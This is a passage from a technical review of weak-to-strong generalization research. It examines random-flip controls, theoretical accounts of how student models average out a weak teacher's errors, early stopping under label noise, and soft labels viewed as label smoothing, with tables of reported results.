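PGR can be misleading in the mixed version. Suppose the original teacher is 80% accurate, random flips reduce its labels to 70%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. If PGR is calculated with the flipped labels as the weak baseline, a student that reaches 80% scores 0.5, even though it is no more accurate than the original teacher.

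A second experiment used full finetuning on the NLP tasks, with six sets of labels that all had the same error rate. One set came from an ordinary weak model. For each of the others, Burns and colleagues started from correct labels and flipped one kind of example:

- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

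The students' PGR varied widely from one set to another, and so did the way their agreement with the labels changed during training. With labels from a real weak model, students often generalized well at first and then started to learn the model's errors. When the errors followed a simple rule, falling on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

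In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak label trivial to copy by writing it into the prompt. Every question ended with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same words with "incorrect", depending on the teacher's answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the extra confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although that method still produced some gain on several tasks.

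The students in this last experiment had the same pretraining as before, so they still had any latent knowledge of the tasks, but the gain nearly vanished. Latent knowledge is evidently not enough for ordinary finetuning to produce a gain when the teacher's answers are very easy to copy.

### Limits of the random-flip control

Comparing a teacher's labels with randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy keeps the student, the questions and the number of wrong labels fixed. Any difference in the results must come from which labels are wrong, so the comparison can show that a student copies some kinds of error more than others.

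The random-flip result on SciQ can't show that the student would have improved without pretraining, because the student still used pretrained features. Those features presumably put similar questions close together, which gave the student sensible groups to average over. A network with random weights might group questions by length or shared words, and the averages would be much less useful. The gain from random flips therefore doesn't measure the generic regularization effect.

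The control doesn't measure how much averaging contributes to an ordinary student's gain either, because random flips also change which questions have good labels. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the teacher is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Random flips at the same accuracy leave 70% of the labels correct in both halves. A student that pools these labels among similar hard questions will usually find a correct majority. It couldn't get this advantage by averaging the teacher's own labels, which would often mislead it on those questions.

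*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) made the same comparison on medical images. The teacher was BiomedCLIP, a 400-million-parameter model trained on biomedical figures and captions. It labeled images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not, and 27.2% of its labels were wrong. The researchers trained some students on 50,000 of these labels and others on 50,000 correct labels with 27.2% flipped at random. They scored the students by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

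Students trained on labels with random flips had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96, while those trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.85, about the same as BiomedCLIP itself. All the students also received between 10 and 1,000 correct labels, but these can't explain the high scores with random flips, because a student trained on 10 correct labels alone scored 0.58, and one that also received the labels with random flips scored 0.95.

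On chest X-rays the result reversed, and students did slightly better with BiomedCLIP's errors than with random ones. Many of the 15 labels in that dataset are rare. If 100 of 5,000 images show a particular condition, randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 72 true positives and nearly 1,400 false ones. In theory the best classifier is unchanged, but 5,000 labels are far too few to find it. BiomedCLIP gave each image a single score for how abnormal it looked, which carried some information about most of the conditions.

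The students in these experiments were much smaller than the teacher, so this was not weak-to-strong training. They had also been pretrained on ordinary photographs, so the experiments don't show what averaging can do without useful features. But they do show that training on randomly flipped labels doesn't always give the best result a student can get from labels of a given accuracy.

### Why larger students copy fewer errors

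Burns and colleagues found in their main experiments that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. The same tendency appeared in the cross-entropy loss. This is a case of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at what their training rewards, here predicting the teacher's labels.

One explanation is that a small model's errors are effectively random for a large one, perhaps because they depend on quirks of the small model's features that have no simple counterpart in the large model's. Research on distillation, which trains a student to reproduce another model's outputs, also finds that students have surprising difficulty doing this even when they have the capacity. The other explanation is that the larger student already has better answers, and the weak labels don't completely override them.

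Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations on a yes-or-no task, where copying fewer errors and correcting more of them are the same thing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide some evidence for the second explanation. They measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For example, if one model is 70% accurate, another is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree on 62% of yes-or-no questions. If they actually agree on 81%, they have covered half the distance from 62% to 100%, and their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure also takes account of the models' probabilities and of different wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.)

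Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from weak-to-strong training on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning each model knows things the other doesn't. This is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because a student that makes different mistakes from its teacher finds the teacher's mistakes harder to predict.

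Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. In the experiment with six sets of labels, the student often started learning the weak model's errors later in training, which shouldn't happen if those errors were completely random to it. And writing the weak label into the prompt shouldn't have removed nearly all of the gain if better answers were enough. Most likely the errors are partly unpredictable to the student, and its pretrained features make the correct pattern easier to learn. It is still unclear whether the student already knew the answers or only had features that helped it group the questions well.

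A 2025 forum post on weak-to-strong generalization predicts that this trend will end when the student becomes so much stronger than the teacher that it can also model the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues have a similar concern about human supervisors, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

### How fixed errors can still average out

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to treating a teacher's errors as noise, because a trained teacher is a fixed function of its input. Its probability of error on any given question is therefore 0 or 1, so the assumption that it flips labels with probability below one half fails on every question the teacher gets wrong.

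Their theory replaces the assumption of random errors with one about neighbors, such as different wordings of the same movie review. Suppose the teacher mislabels one review but correctly labels ten paraphrases of it, and the student gives all 11 the same answer. The student disagrees with ten of the teacher's labels if it copies the error, but only one if it corrects it. Training therefore favors the correction, even though the teacher's error wasn't random.

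The theory makes two assumptions about a class of examples:

- **Robustness:** the student usually gives neighbors the same answer. In the simplest version of the theorem it always does so on most examples, but Lang and colleagues also prove a version in which most examples only have to get the same answer as most of their neighbors.
- **Expansion:** correctly labeled examples have enough wrongly labeled neighbors. If a set of examples makes up a share u of the correctly labeled ones, its neighbors make up more than a share c × u of the wrongly labeled ones. This has to hold only for sufficiently large sets of a kind that the student could produce.

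Let α be the teacher's error rate on the class, and D the share of its labels with which the student disagrees. If the student is fully robust and D is not too large, then

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

If the teacher mislabels 20% of examples, the student disagrees with 20% of the teacher's labels, and c is 0.9, then the student's error is at most 13%. If c were 0.5, the limit would be 25%, which does not guarantee any improvement over the teacher. The theorem's guarantee weakens as the teacher's errors cluster more closely together, away from correct labels.

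A second theorem covers examples that the teacher does not label. The student never trains on these, but it can still do well on them if they have labeled neighbors. Its error on them is at most (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)), provided that they have both correctly and wrongly labeled neighbors in suitable proportions. If c is 1, the teacher's error α is 20%, and the disagreement D is 25%, the student is wrong on at most about 8% of the unlabeled examples.

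Lang and colleagues tested the theory on movie reviews from IMDb. Their teacher was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

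| Reviews | Teacher's error on the reviews it labeled | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on reviews with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference. Lang and colleagues used language models to generate paraphrases and estimated expansion at 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. The corresponding upper bounds on the student's error were 5% and 37%. This is one small task, and the researchers searched for the worst-expanding sets by a rough method that could miss some. Still, a theory based only on the teacher's error rate would not explain why the student improved on one class and not the other.

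The student's features matter a great deal. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier based on word counts could learn to look only for "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce the teacher's rule exactly and have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. The SentenceBERT student did better because its features put reviews with similar meanings close together.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory by examining where the useful neighbors come from. It attributes the correction of wrong labels to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can use. In the movie task, an overlap example might be a review that says "incredible" and also praises the film in subtler ways. The student can learn the subtler pattern from such reviews and apply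 it to other reviews.

Averaging out the teacher's errors can depend on pretraining, because a real language model may have learned in pretraining which inputs are similar enough to average over. Knowing that two reviews mean the same thing is different from knowing whether either one is positive, but it is still relevant to the task. A student without this knowledge might gain much less from the same labels and regularization.

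### When errors follow a shortcut

Systematic errors are harder to remove because additional labels usually repeat them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in its regression setting, that training on biased weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, meaning that the student's predictions would not converge on the correct function even with unlimited data.

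But a student doesn't inherit every systematic error. As in the misfit theorem, a linear student can leave out the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 when the larger part of the teachers' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it lies inside. They also show that even unlimited unlabeled data may not reveal which case applies, because the same teacher predictions can be compatible with a gain or a loss.

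A common kind of systematic error comes from a spurious correlation, a pattern that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In photographs, for example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model that relies on the background will do badly on photographs with unusual backgrounds.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how this affects a student when the minority's share of the teacher's training data, m, differs from its share of the student's, s. In the paper's regression model, the teacher's error from the spurious feature is proportional to (t − m)², where t is the minority's share of the test data. If the student represents the background in a completely different way from the teacher and has plenty of weak labels, the corresponding part of the student's error is proportional to (s −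 m)², with the same constant.

When s equals m, the student avoids this part of the error entirely. Training balanced the teacher's errors across the mixture of backgrounds in its data. A student that can't represent how the teacher uses the background averages over backgrounds, so these errors cancel if its own data has the same mixture. Otherwise, some of the error remains, and the student learns it as part of the task.

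For example, suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The teacher's spurious error is then proportional to 0.1² = 0.01, and the student's to 0.3² = 0.09. The student may still gain overall, because it removes some of the effect of noise in the teacher's labels. But if the two groups are different enough, the larger spurious error outweighs this benefit, and the student does worse than its teacher however many weak labels it has.

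Liu and colleagues then tested five pretrained image models in various pairs on four datasets with such correlations. These included birds against land or water backgrounds, and faces in which age correlated with gender. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the teacher had trained on data with few or no minority examples, students gained on all four datasets if their data had the same imbalance, but their average gain shrank as their data became more balanced. Adding minority examples would normally help a model avoid the shortcut, but this teacher was likely to mislabel them.

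The students probably succeeded partly because of how they were trained. The researchers froze the pretrained features and trained only a final classifier, so the students couldn't develop new features for the teacher's shortcut. Full finetuning would allow that, and a student that learned the shortcut would copy errors that these students averaged out.

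## Early stopping and the order in which labels are learned

Early stopping can produce a gain only if the student learns the correct labels before the teacher's errors. Research on noisy labels, much of it older than weak-to-strong training, shows that neural networks often learn correct labels before incorrect ones.

### Shared patterns before exceptions

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared image networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or random inputs. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong, so some examples evidently fit patterns it learns quickly. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Networks also took longer to fit noisy data, and adding examples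 slowed training more when the data was noisy, since learning one random example doesn't help with another. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns before they memorize individual examples.

The arithmetic of cross-entropy helps explain this order. Take 100 of the similar questions from the earlier example, 70 with correct labels and 30 with wrong ones, and suppose the student gives the correct answer the same probability p on all of them. The correct labels push the student toward the correct answer with a total strength of 70(1 − p), and the wrong labels push it away with a total strength of 30p. At p = 0.5, these strengths are 35 and 15, so the student improves quickly. At p = 0.7, both are 21 and cancel out, and the student's top answer is correct on every question, as before.

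After that, the student can lower its loss only by using differences between questions. Each wrong label now pushes with a strength of 0.7 and each correct one with only 0.3, so with further training the student mostly memorizes the wrong labels. Its agreement with the training labels can then rise from 70% to 100%, but it may repeat the memorized errors on new questions that resemble the training questions. The student would have kept its perfect score if training had stopped at the balance point.

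Wrong labels can cancel out even when they far outnumber correct ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labeled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labeled one. About 11 labels in 101 were then correct, barely more than chance, yet the network classified over 90% of test images correctly. We can't tell from this experiment which labels the network learned first.

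Other researchers tried to prolong the early phase of training. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), by Sheng Liu and colleagues, adds a term to the loss that keeps a network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones. When the researchers left out this term and only used the averaged predictions as training targets, the targets eventually came to match the wrong labels and accuracy fell.

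In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several kinds of image network on partly random labels and also found that test accuracy rose early, peaked and then declined. These networks started from random weights, so the peak doesn't require pretraining. Simple classifiers attached to the networks' inner layers usually lost much less accuracy than the networks' own outputs. A network that has memorized wrong labels may therefore still contain the general pattern it learned earlier. In many cases, Ketha and Ramaswamy recovered some of the lost accuracy by editing the last layer's weights, without further training.

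### Overfitting without repetition

Overfitting usually means memorizing particular training examples, which tends to take several passes through the data. In weak-to-strong training, overfitting can happen within a single epoch, when the student sees each example only once.

This is because a teacher's systematic errors recur in new examples. If the teacher labels every sarcastic review positive, the student can learn that mistake from a thousand different sarcastic reviews without seeing any of them twice. The student gets better at predicting the teacher's labels on new reviews, so in one sense it isn't overfitting, even though its accuracy against the correct labels gets worse.

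Burns and colleagues observed this in reward modeling, where students trained for one epoch. When teacher and student were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the epoch ended.

Held-out weak labels are a poor guide to when this decline begins, because they contain the same systematic errors as the training labels. In the earlier example, the teacher is 70% accurate, and the student agrees with it on 92% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. That student is 76.4% accurate and agrees with the teacher 82.4% of the time. If further training raises the two agreement rates to 95% and 80%, overall agreement rises to 90.5% but accuracy drops to 72.5%. Picking the checkpoint with the best score on held-out weak labels would therefore select the later, worse student.

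Such a rule can still help when the student starts memorizing random errors, since those don't recur in the held-out set, but it may encourage overfitting to systematic errors, which do.

Copying is also a problem when the answers are solutions to math problems. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found significant overfitting in three series of language models, which they attribute to the students' strong ability to fit wrong labels. Filtering out wrong labels could lower the quality of the remaining questions and make the student do badly on hard ones. Their method improves both labels and questions, and raised PGR to as much as 100% for some models.

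### What stopping added in the OpenAI experiments

To measure how much overfitting reduced accuracy, Burns and colleagues compared three checkpoints: the final one, the one with the best accuracy on held-out weak labels, and the one with the best accuracy on correct test labels. They call choosing by correct labels "cheating" because a weak supervisor wouldn't have those labels.

| Setting | Benefit of stopping by correct labels | Compared with |
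|---|---|---|
| NLP, plain finetuning | About 15 points of PGR | End of training |
| NLP, plain finetuning | About 10 points | Stopping by weak labels |
| NLP, plain finetuning, large gaps | About 15 points | Stopping by weak labels |
| NLP, confidence loss, large gaps | About 5 points | Stopping by weak labels |
| Reward modeling, plain finetuning | About 5 points | End of training |

Subtracting the second row from the first suggests that early stopping based on weak labels added about 5 points of PGR on the NLP tasks. It could not add the other 10 points, probably in large part because the student was learning errors that also appeared in the held-out weak labels.

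The estimate is rough. The NLP results are medians over many tasks and model pairs, and the difference between two medians need not be the typical benefit. Suppose three runs end with PGRs of 20%, 30% and 40%, and stopping early raises only the first, to 35%. The median rises from 30% to 35%, although two of the three runs didn't change. The best checkpoint's score is also slightly too high, as Burns and colleagues point out, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be one that noise has raised. This inflates both the 15 and the 10, so the error should mostly cancel in their difference.

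The confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, reduced overfitting. With the smallest teacher and largest student, it also raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Stopping plain finetuning at the ideal point, before late overfitting, added only about 15 points when the gap between teacher and student was large, which would bring 25% to around 40%. Most of the improvement from the confidence loss must therefore have come from making the student better than it was at any point in an ordinary run.

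Burns and colleagues describe the NLP runs inconsistently. They write in their discussion of imitation that larger students copied fewer errors despite "not using early stopping", but in an appendix they state that they used weak labels to decide when to stop training the NLP students. The imitation results might come from the end-of-training checkpoints, which they also evaluated, but they don't say so.

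The finding doesn't depend on the answer. The chess and reward modeling students had no early stopping, and their agreement with the teacher also fell as they got larger. Stopping at the best score on held-out weak labels favors checkpoints that agree with the teacher, so it probably didn't cause the low agreement in the largest students.

### Early correction in a student without pretraining

Early stopping can produce almost all of the gain in a student that starts from random weights. Oh and colleagues show this with artificial images made of three patches, two containing signals about the correct label and one containing noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The hard signals appear with either a positive or a negative sign, so they cancel out in the teacher, which is a linear network. The student can use different nonlinear units for the two signs.

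In their simulation, 40% of images had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The teacher did well whenever an easy signal was present and guessed on the rest, for an accuracy of 85%. It was thus right on nearly all the images with both signals and on half of those with only hard ones, which means that about three-quarters of the images containing a hard signal had correct labels. The student could learn the hard signal from this majority. (This is another case of the overlap examples described earlier.)

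The outcome depended on how many images the teacher labeled:

- With 75 images, the student fitted all the weak labels and was about as accurate as the teacher on new images.
- With 2,000, it again fitted all the weak labels, including the wrong ones, but beat the teacher.
- With 20,000, it became nearly perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with most of the wrong labels. Further training then made it worse.

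Oh and colleagues prove that, when data is abundant, the student at some early point in training gives the correct answer on every training image, including the mislabeled ones. They observed the later decline in simulations but did not prove it. Their explanation resembles the cross-entropy arithmetic above. Once the student has fitted the correct labels, those labels have little further effect, and the wrong labels on hard images start to undo what it has learned.

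Early stopping is therefore necessary for the gain with 20,000 images but not with 2,000. The random feature students discussed earlier always need it, because they train on unlimited weak labels.

Oh and colleagues also tried a modified handwritten-digit dataset. They darkened some digits to make them hard to see, surrounded all of them with noise, and had the networks judge whether a pair of digits was even or odd. All students trained for 300 epochs.

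| Images labeled by the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts. But each figure is an average of five runs, and the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points, so the pattern supports the theory only weakly.

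### When training to the end is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, give evidence that early stopping does not always help when many labels are wrong. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. Images of automobiles, each randomly labeled "cat" or "dog", made up 20% of the training set. Small or shallow networks got worse at distinguishing cats from dogs as they memorized the automobiles. Large, deep networks got their best test results after they had fitted every random label, with little or no decline afterward.

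The result held with a different loss, altered training images and various batch sizes, and when up to 80% of the labels were random. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of automobiles, the large networks again declined little, although some dropped visibly. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesize that large, deep image networks with competitive test performance don't benefit from early stopping, even under heavy label noise.

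They also analyze a simpler model in which this can be proved. A kernel is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and the model answers a new question by combining the training examples according to their similarity to it. In high dimensions, only two properties of the kernel matter. One is the strength μ₁ of its linear part, which learns the rule that examples share. The other is the strength μ⋆ of the remaining part, which allows the model to fit an individual label with little effect on other inputs. If a share ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when

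μ₁/μ⋆ > [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

With 10% random labels the threshold is 1.03, and with 40% it is 0.55, so early stopping helps for more kernels when there is more noise. The number of training examples doesn't affect the threshold. Below the threshold, the test error falls until the model has fitted every label. At the threshold, the fully trained model has a lower error than a model with any other kernel in the family, at any stopping time.

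Even above the threshold, the benefit of early stopping can be tiny. For one kernel, whose ratio is 0.73, stopping starts to help when more than 26% of the labels are random, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová find an improvement of only tenths of a percentage point.

This seems at odds with the declines that Ketha and Ramaswamy found, some of them in ResNet-18, a fairly deep network. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and training recipes and the hypothesis covers only networks that perform competitively. But it's still unclear which features of a network or its training prevent the decline, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how real networks would come to behave like the best kernel.

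The important limitation for weak-to-strong training is that these labels were random. A network can memorize a random label as an isolated exception, but learning the pattern behind a teacher's systematic error also changes its answers on new inputs. So the hypothesis is compatible with the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw. If it also holds for large language models, the decline in the students' performance was probably due more to systematic errors than to random ones. But extending the hypothesis to these models from image networks trained from scratch is a considerable leap.

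### Choosing when to stop without correct labels

Correct validation labels would be an extra source of supervision, which a weak-to-strong experiment is supposed to do without. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, offer a stopping rule called Label Wave that needs no validation labels of any kind. After each epoch, it counts the training examples on which the network's prediction has changed since the previous epoch:

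changes at epoch t = number of examples whose predicted class differs between epochs t − 1 and t

Label Wave counts the training examples whose predicted label changes from one epoch to the next. This count falls while the network learns the general pattern. It rises again when the network starts fitting wrong labels, because fitting them changes its predictions on many other examples. Label Wave smooths the count over several epochs and selects the network from the epoch where the smoothed count reaches its first local minimum.

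In nearly all of the reported tests, mostly on images, the network selected with Label Wave was within one percentage point of the best one in the run. On a standard image dataset with 40% of labels replaced at random, it scored 81.6%, against 81.8% for the best checkpoint. Setting aside a fifth of the noisy data for validation gave only 78.9%, partly because the network then had less to train on. Label Wave also worked when the errors depended on the image, scoring 76.8% with 40% errors, against 77.7% for the best checkpoint.

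This is promising for weak-to-strong training, where errors also depend on the input, but there are two obstacles. A language model may overfit within one epoch, so the rule would have to compare predictions on a fixed set of examples every few hundred steps. The student might also shift gradually from the correct pattern to the teacher's, without the burst of changing predictions that Label Wave relies on. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the rule doesn't apply when very few labels are wrong, since there may be no such burst. If the rule did work, it could recover some of the 10 points of PGR that stopping by weak labels missed on the NLP tasks.

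### How much of the gain stopping could explain

The benefit relevant to the reported gains is that of the stopping rule the researchers used, which is smaller than the benefit of using correct labels to decide when to stop.

| Setting | Stopping rule used | Reported gain | Part due to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | Held-out weak labels | PGR from over 20% to over 50% | About 5 points |
| Reward modeling | None | PGR of about 10% | None |
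| Chess | None | PGR from near 0 to above 40% | None |
| Oh and colleagues, 20,000 images | Best early moment | Nearly perfect accuracy | Nearly all |
| Oh and colleagues, 2,000 images | None | Student beats teacher | None |

On the NLP tasks, 5 points would be about a quarter of a 20-point gain and a tenth of a 50-point one. These shares assume the benefit was similar across model pairs, which it may not have been.

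The OpenAI students' training runs were also short, which limits copying even if no one chooses a checkpoint. Measuring the effect of the short runs would require training the students until they had fitted their weak labels, then checking how much of the gain remained. Comparing checkpoints within a two-epoch run can't show this, so the estimate of 5 points applies only to the NLP stopping rule, and the effect of brief training could be larger.

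## Soft labels as label smoothing

In OpenAI's NLP and reward modeling experiments, the students trained on soft labels, which can limit how much a student copies its teacher even when training runs to the end. The chess students gained without soft labels, but soft labels may still account for part of the gain in the other two settings. The size of that part depends on what a soft label contains besides the teacher's answer.

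### The three parts of a soft label

With K classes and a smoothing rate α between 0 and 1, label smoothing turns a hard label q into

q′(c) = (1 − α)q(c) + α/K

where q(c) is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class. On a yes-or-no task, a rate of 0.2 turns "yes" into 90% yes and 10% no.

Distillation usually mixes the correct label with a teacher's probabilities t(c) instead of a uniform distribution:

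q′(c) = (1 − α)q(c) + αt(c)

Researchers often soften the teacher's probabilities using a temperature T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 2 turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. They usually soften the student's predictions in the same way before comparing them with the teacher's.

The two formulas agree if the teacher gives every class the same probability. Weak-to-strong training with soft labels sets α to 1, which removes the correct label and leaves only the teacher's probabilities.

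Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph and gives 70% to dog, 25% to wolf and 5% to truck, and its average confidence in its top answer across the dataset is 80%. Its label has three parts, which can be removed one at a time:

| Label | Dog | Wolf | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's soft label | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Without similarities between wrong classes | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Without confidence that varies by example | 80% | 10% | 10% |
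| Without any smoothing (hard label) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is ordinary label smoothing with a rate of 0.3. Unlike that row, the original label also shows that the teacher was less confident than usual and gave wolf a much higher probability than truck.

A yes-or-no task has only one wrong class, so soft labels can't show similarities between wrong classes. The OpenAI NLP tasks and reward modeling all had this form. Soft labels could therefore help those students only through smoothing or through confidence that varies across examples. Findings from the distillation literature may not carry over to these tasks, because that literature mostly studies image datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes.

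### What smoothing can do about a wrong label

Smoothing by itself can't correct a wrong label. A wrong "no" becomes 90% no and 10% yes, and a student that fits this target still answers no.

Label smoothing can reduce the pressure to memorize. In the earlier group of 100 similar questions, 70 of them labeled correctly, the pushes from hard labels balance when the student gives the correct answer a probability of 70%. At that point, each wrong label pushes with a strength of 0.7 and each correct one with a strength of 0.3. A smoothing rate of 0.2 moves the balance point to 66% and lowers the strengths to 0.56 and 0.24. The student then has 20% less to gain from telling the questions apart, but its top answer at the balance point and the ratio of the two strengths stay the same.

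Confidence that varies by example can do more. Suppose the correct answer to ten similar questions is yes. The teacher labels four of them 95% yes and the other six 55% no. With hard labels, the majority is wrong, and a student that gives all ten questions the same answer will say no. With soft labels, the average probability of yes is

(4 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.45) / 10 = 0.65

so the student says yes. No amount of uniform smoothing can achieve this. It only moves the average from 40% toward 50%, without ever crossing it.

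The student in this example improves on the teacher by using the teacher's uncertainty, and all it knows about the task is which questions are similar. If the teacher were instead 55% sure of six correct answers and 95% sure of four wrong ones, the average probability it gave the correct answer would be 35%. A student trained on those soft labels would learn the wrong answer, even though most of the teacher's answers were right. The value of soft labels therefore depends on whether the teacher is less confident when it is wrong.

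### Networks that learn from worse networks

The closest precedent for the smoothing explanation predates weak-to-strong training. People had usually explained distillation's benefits by the class similarities that a good teacher passes on to a smaller student. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* by using teachers that should have had little of value to pass on.

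They began by having a smaller network teach a larger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the network ResNet18 reached 75.87% accuracy when trained on correct labels alone. Its accuracy rose to 77.28% when it also learned from MobileNetV2, a smaller network with 68.38% accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, learning from a MobileNetV2 with 55.06% accuracy raised ResNet18's accuracy from 63.44% to 64.12%.

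They then used teachers that had barely been trained. A ResNet18 trained for one epoch classified only 15.48% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, but using it as the teacher raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet18 raised it to 71.05%, so the one-epoch teacher provided 85% of the fully trained teacher's benefit. The results on Tiny-ImageNet were less consistent. A one-epoch teacher with 9.41% accuracy improved MobileNetV2 by 1.16 points, compared with 1.64 for the fully trained teacher, but improved ShuffleNetV2, another small network, by only 0.15 points, compared with 0.68.

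Finally, Yuan and colleagues trained networks without a teacher. They wrote a target by hand that gave the correct class 99% of the probability and split the rest evenly among the other classes, then softened it with a temperature of at least 20. At a temperature of 20, with 100 classes, the correct class gets about 1.6% and each wrong class just under 1%. This target contains no information about which classes are similar, and its confidence is the same for every image. The table gives the CIFAR-100 accuracy of three of the four networks they tested this way.

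| Student | Correct labels only | With label smoothing | With hand-made target | With a larger, trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 69.32% | 70.88% | 71.05% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34% | 70.83% | 72.09% | 72.05% |
| ResNet18 | 75.87% | 77.26% | 77.36% | 77.19% |

The hand-made target was about as good as a real teacher. Plain label smoothing matched the teacher for ResNet18 but gave only about a third of the benefit for the two smaller networks. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the hand-made target raised the accuracy of four networks by 0.34 to 0.65 points, while label smoothing changed it by −0.04 to +0.61 points.

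Yuan and colleagues concluded that regularization is at least as important in distillation as information about which classes are similar. They describe distillation as a learned form of label smoothing.

The 2023 reply *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing: Fact or Fallacy?* disputes this. Label smoothing is supposed to make a network less confident, so a single case where distillation makes a student more confident would count against treating the two as equivalent. The paper looks for such cases in four classification tasks and presents its results as evidence against seeing distillation as smoothing, or as regularization more generally. Each experiment used only one random seed, which makes the exact accuracies less reliable but matters less for a counterexample.

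Yuan and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to weak-to-strong training, even if they are right about distillation, because their students always had the correct labels as well as the teacher's. If the correct label has a weight of 0.5, and a bad teacher gives the right class 5% and a wrong one 30%, the mixture gives the right class 52.5% and the wrong one 15%. Without the correct label, the wrong class would have the highest probability.

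Because the training mixture includes the correct labels, the teacher only has to keep the student from fitting them too closely. A weak-to-strong student gets labels only from its teacher, so a teacher that is right 15% of the time would be a serious problem. Yuan and colleagues also use a different baseline, networks trained on correct labels, which are strong ceilings in weak-to-strong terms. Training on the correct labels alone gives a PGR of 1, so ResNet18's 77.28% corresponds to a PGR of 1.19.

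### Taking the teacher's probabilities apart

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, had already tried to separate the parts of a soft label. Their students had the same architecture as their teachers but started from new random weights. The experiments included two controls:

- Confidence weighting uses the correct hard labels but gives each example a weight proportional to the teacher's highest probability. This keeps the varying confidence and removes the similarities.
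- Permutation keeps the teacher's highest probability in place and shuffles the others among the remaining classes. This keeps the smoothing and the confidence, and scrambles the similarities.

The table gives test error on CIFAR-100 for four networks of the DenseNet type, whose names refer to their depth and width.

| Network | Teacher | Student, full soft labels | Student, permuted labels | Student, confidence weighting |
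|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
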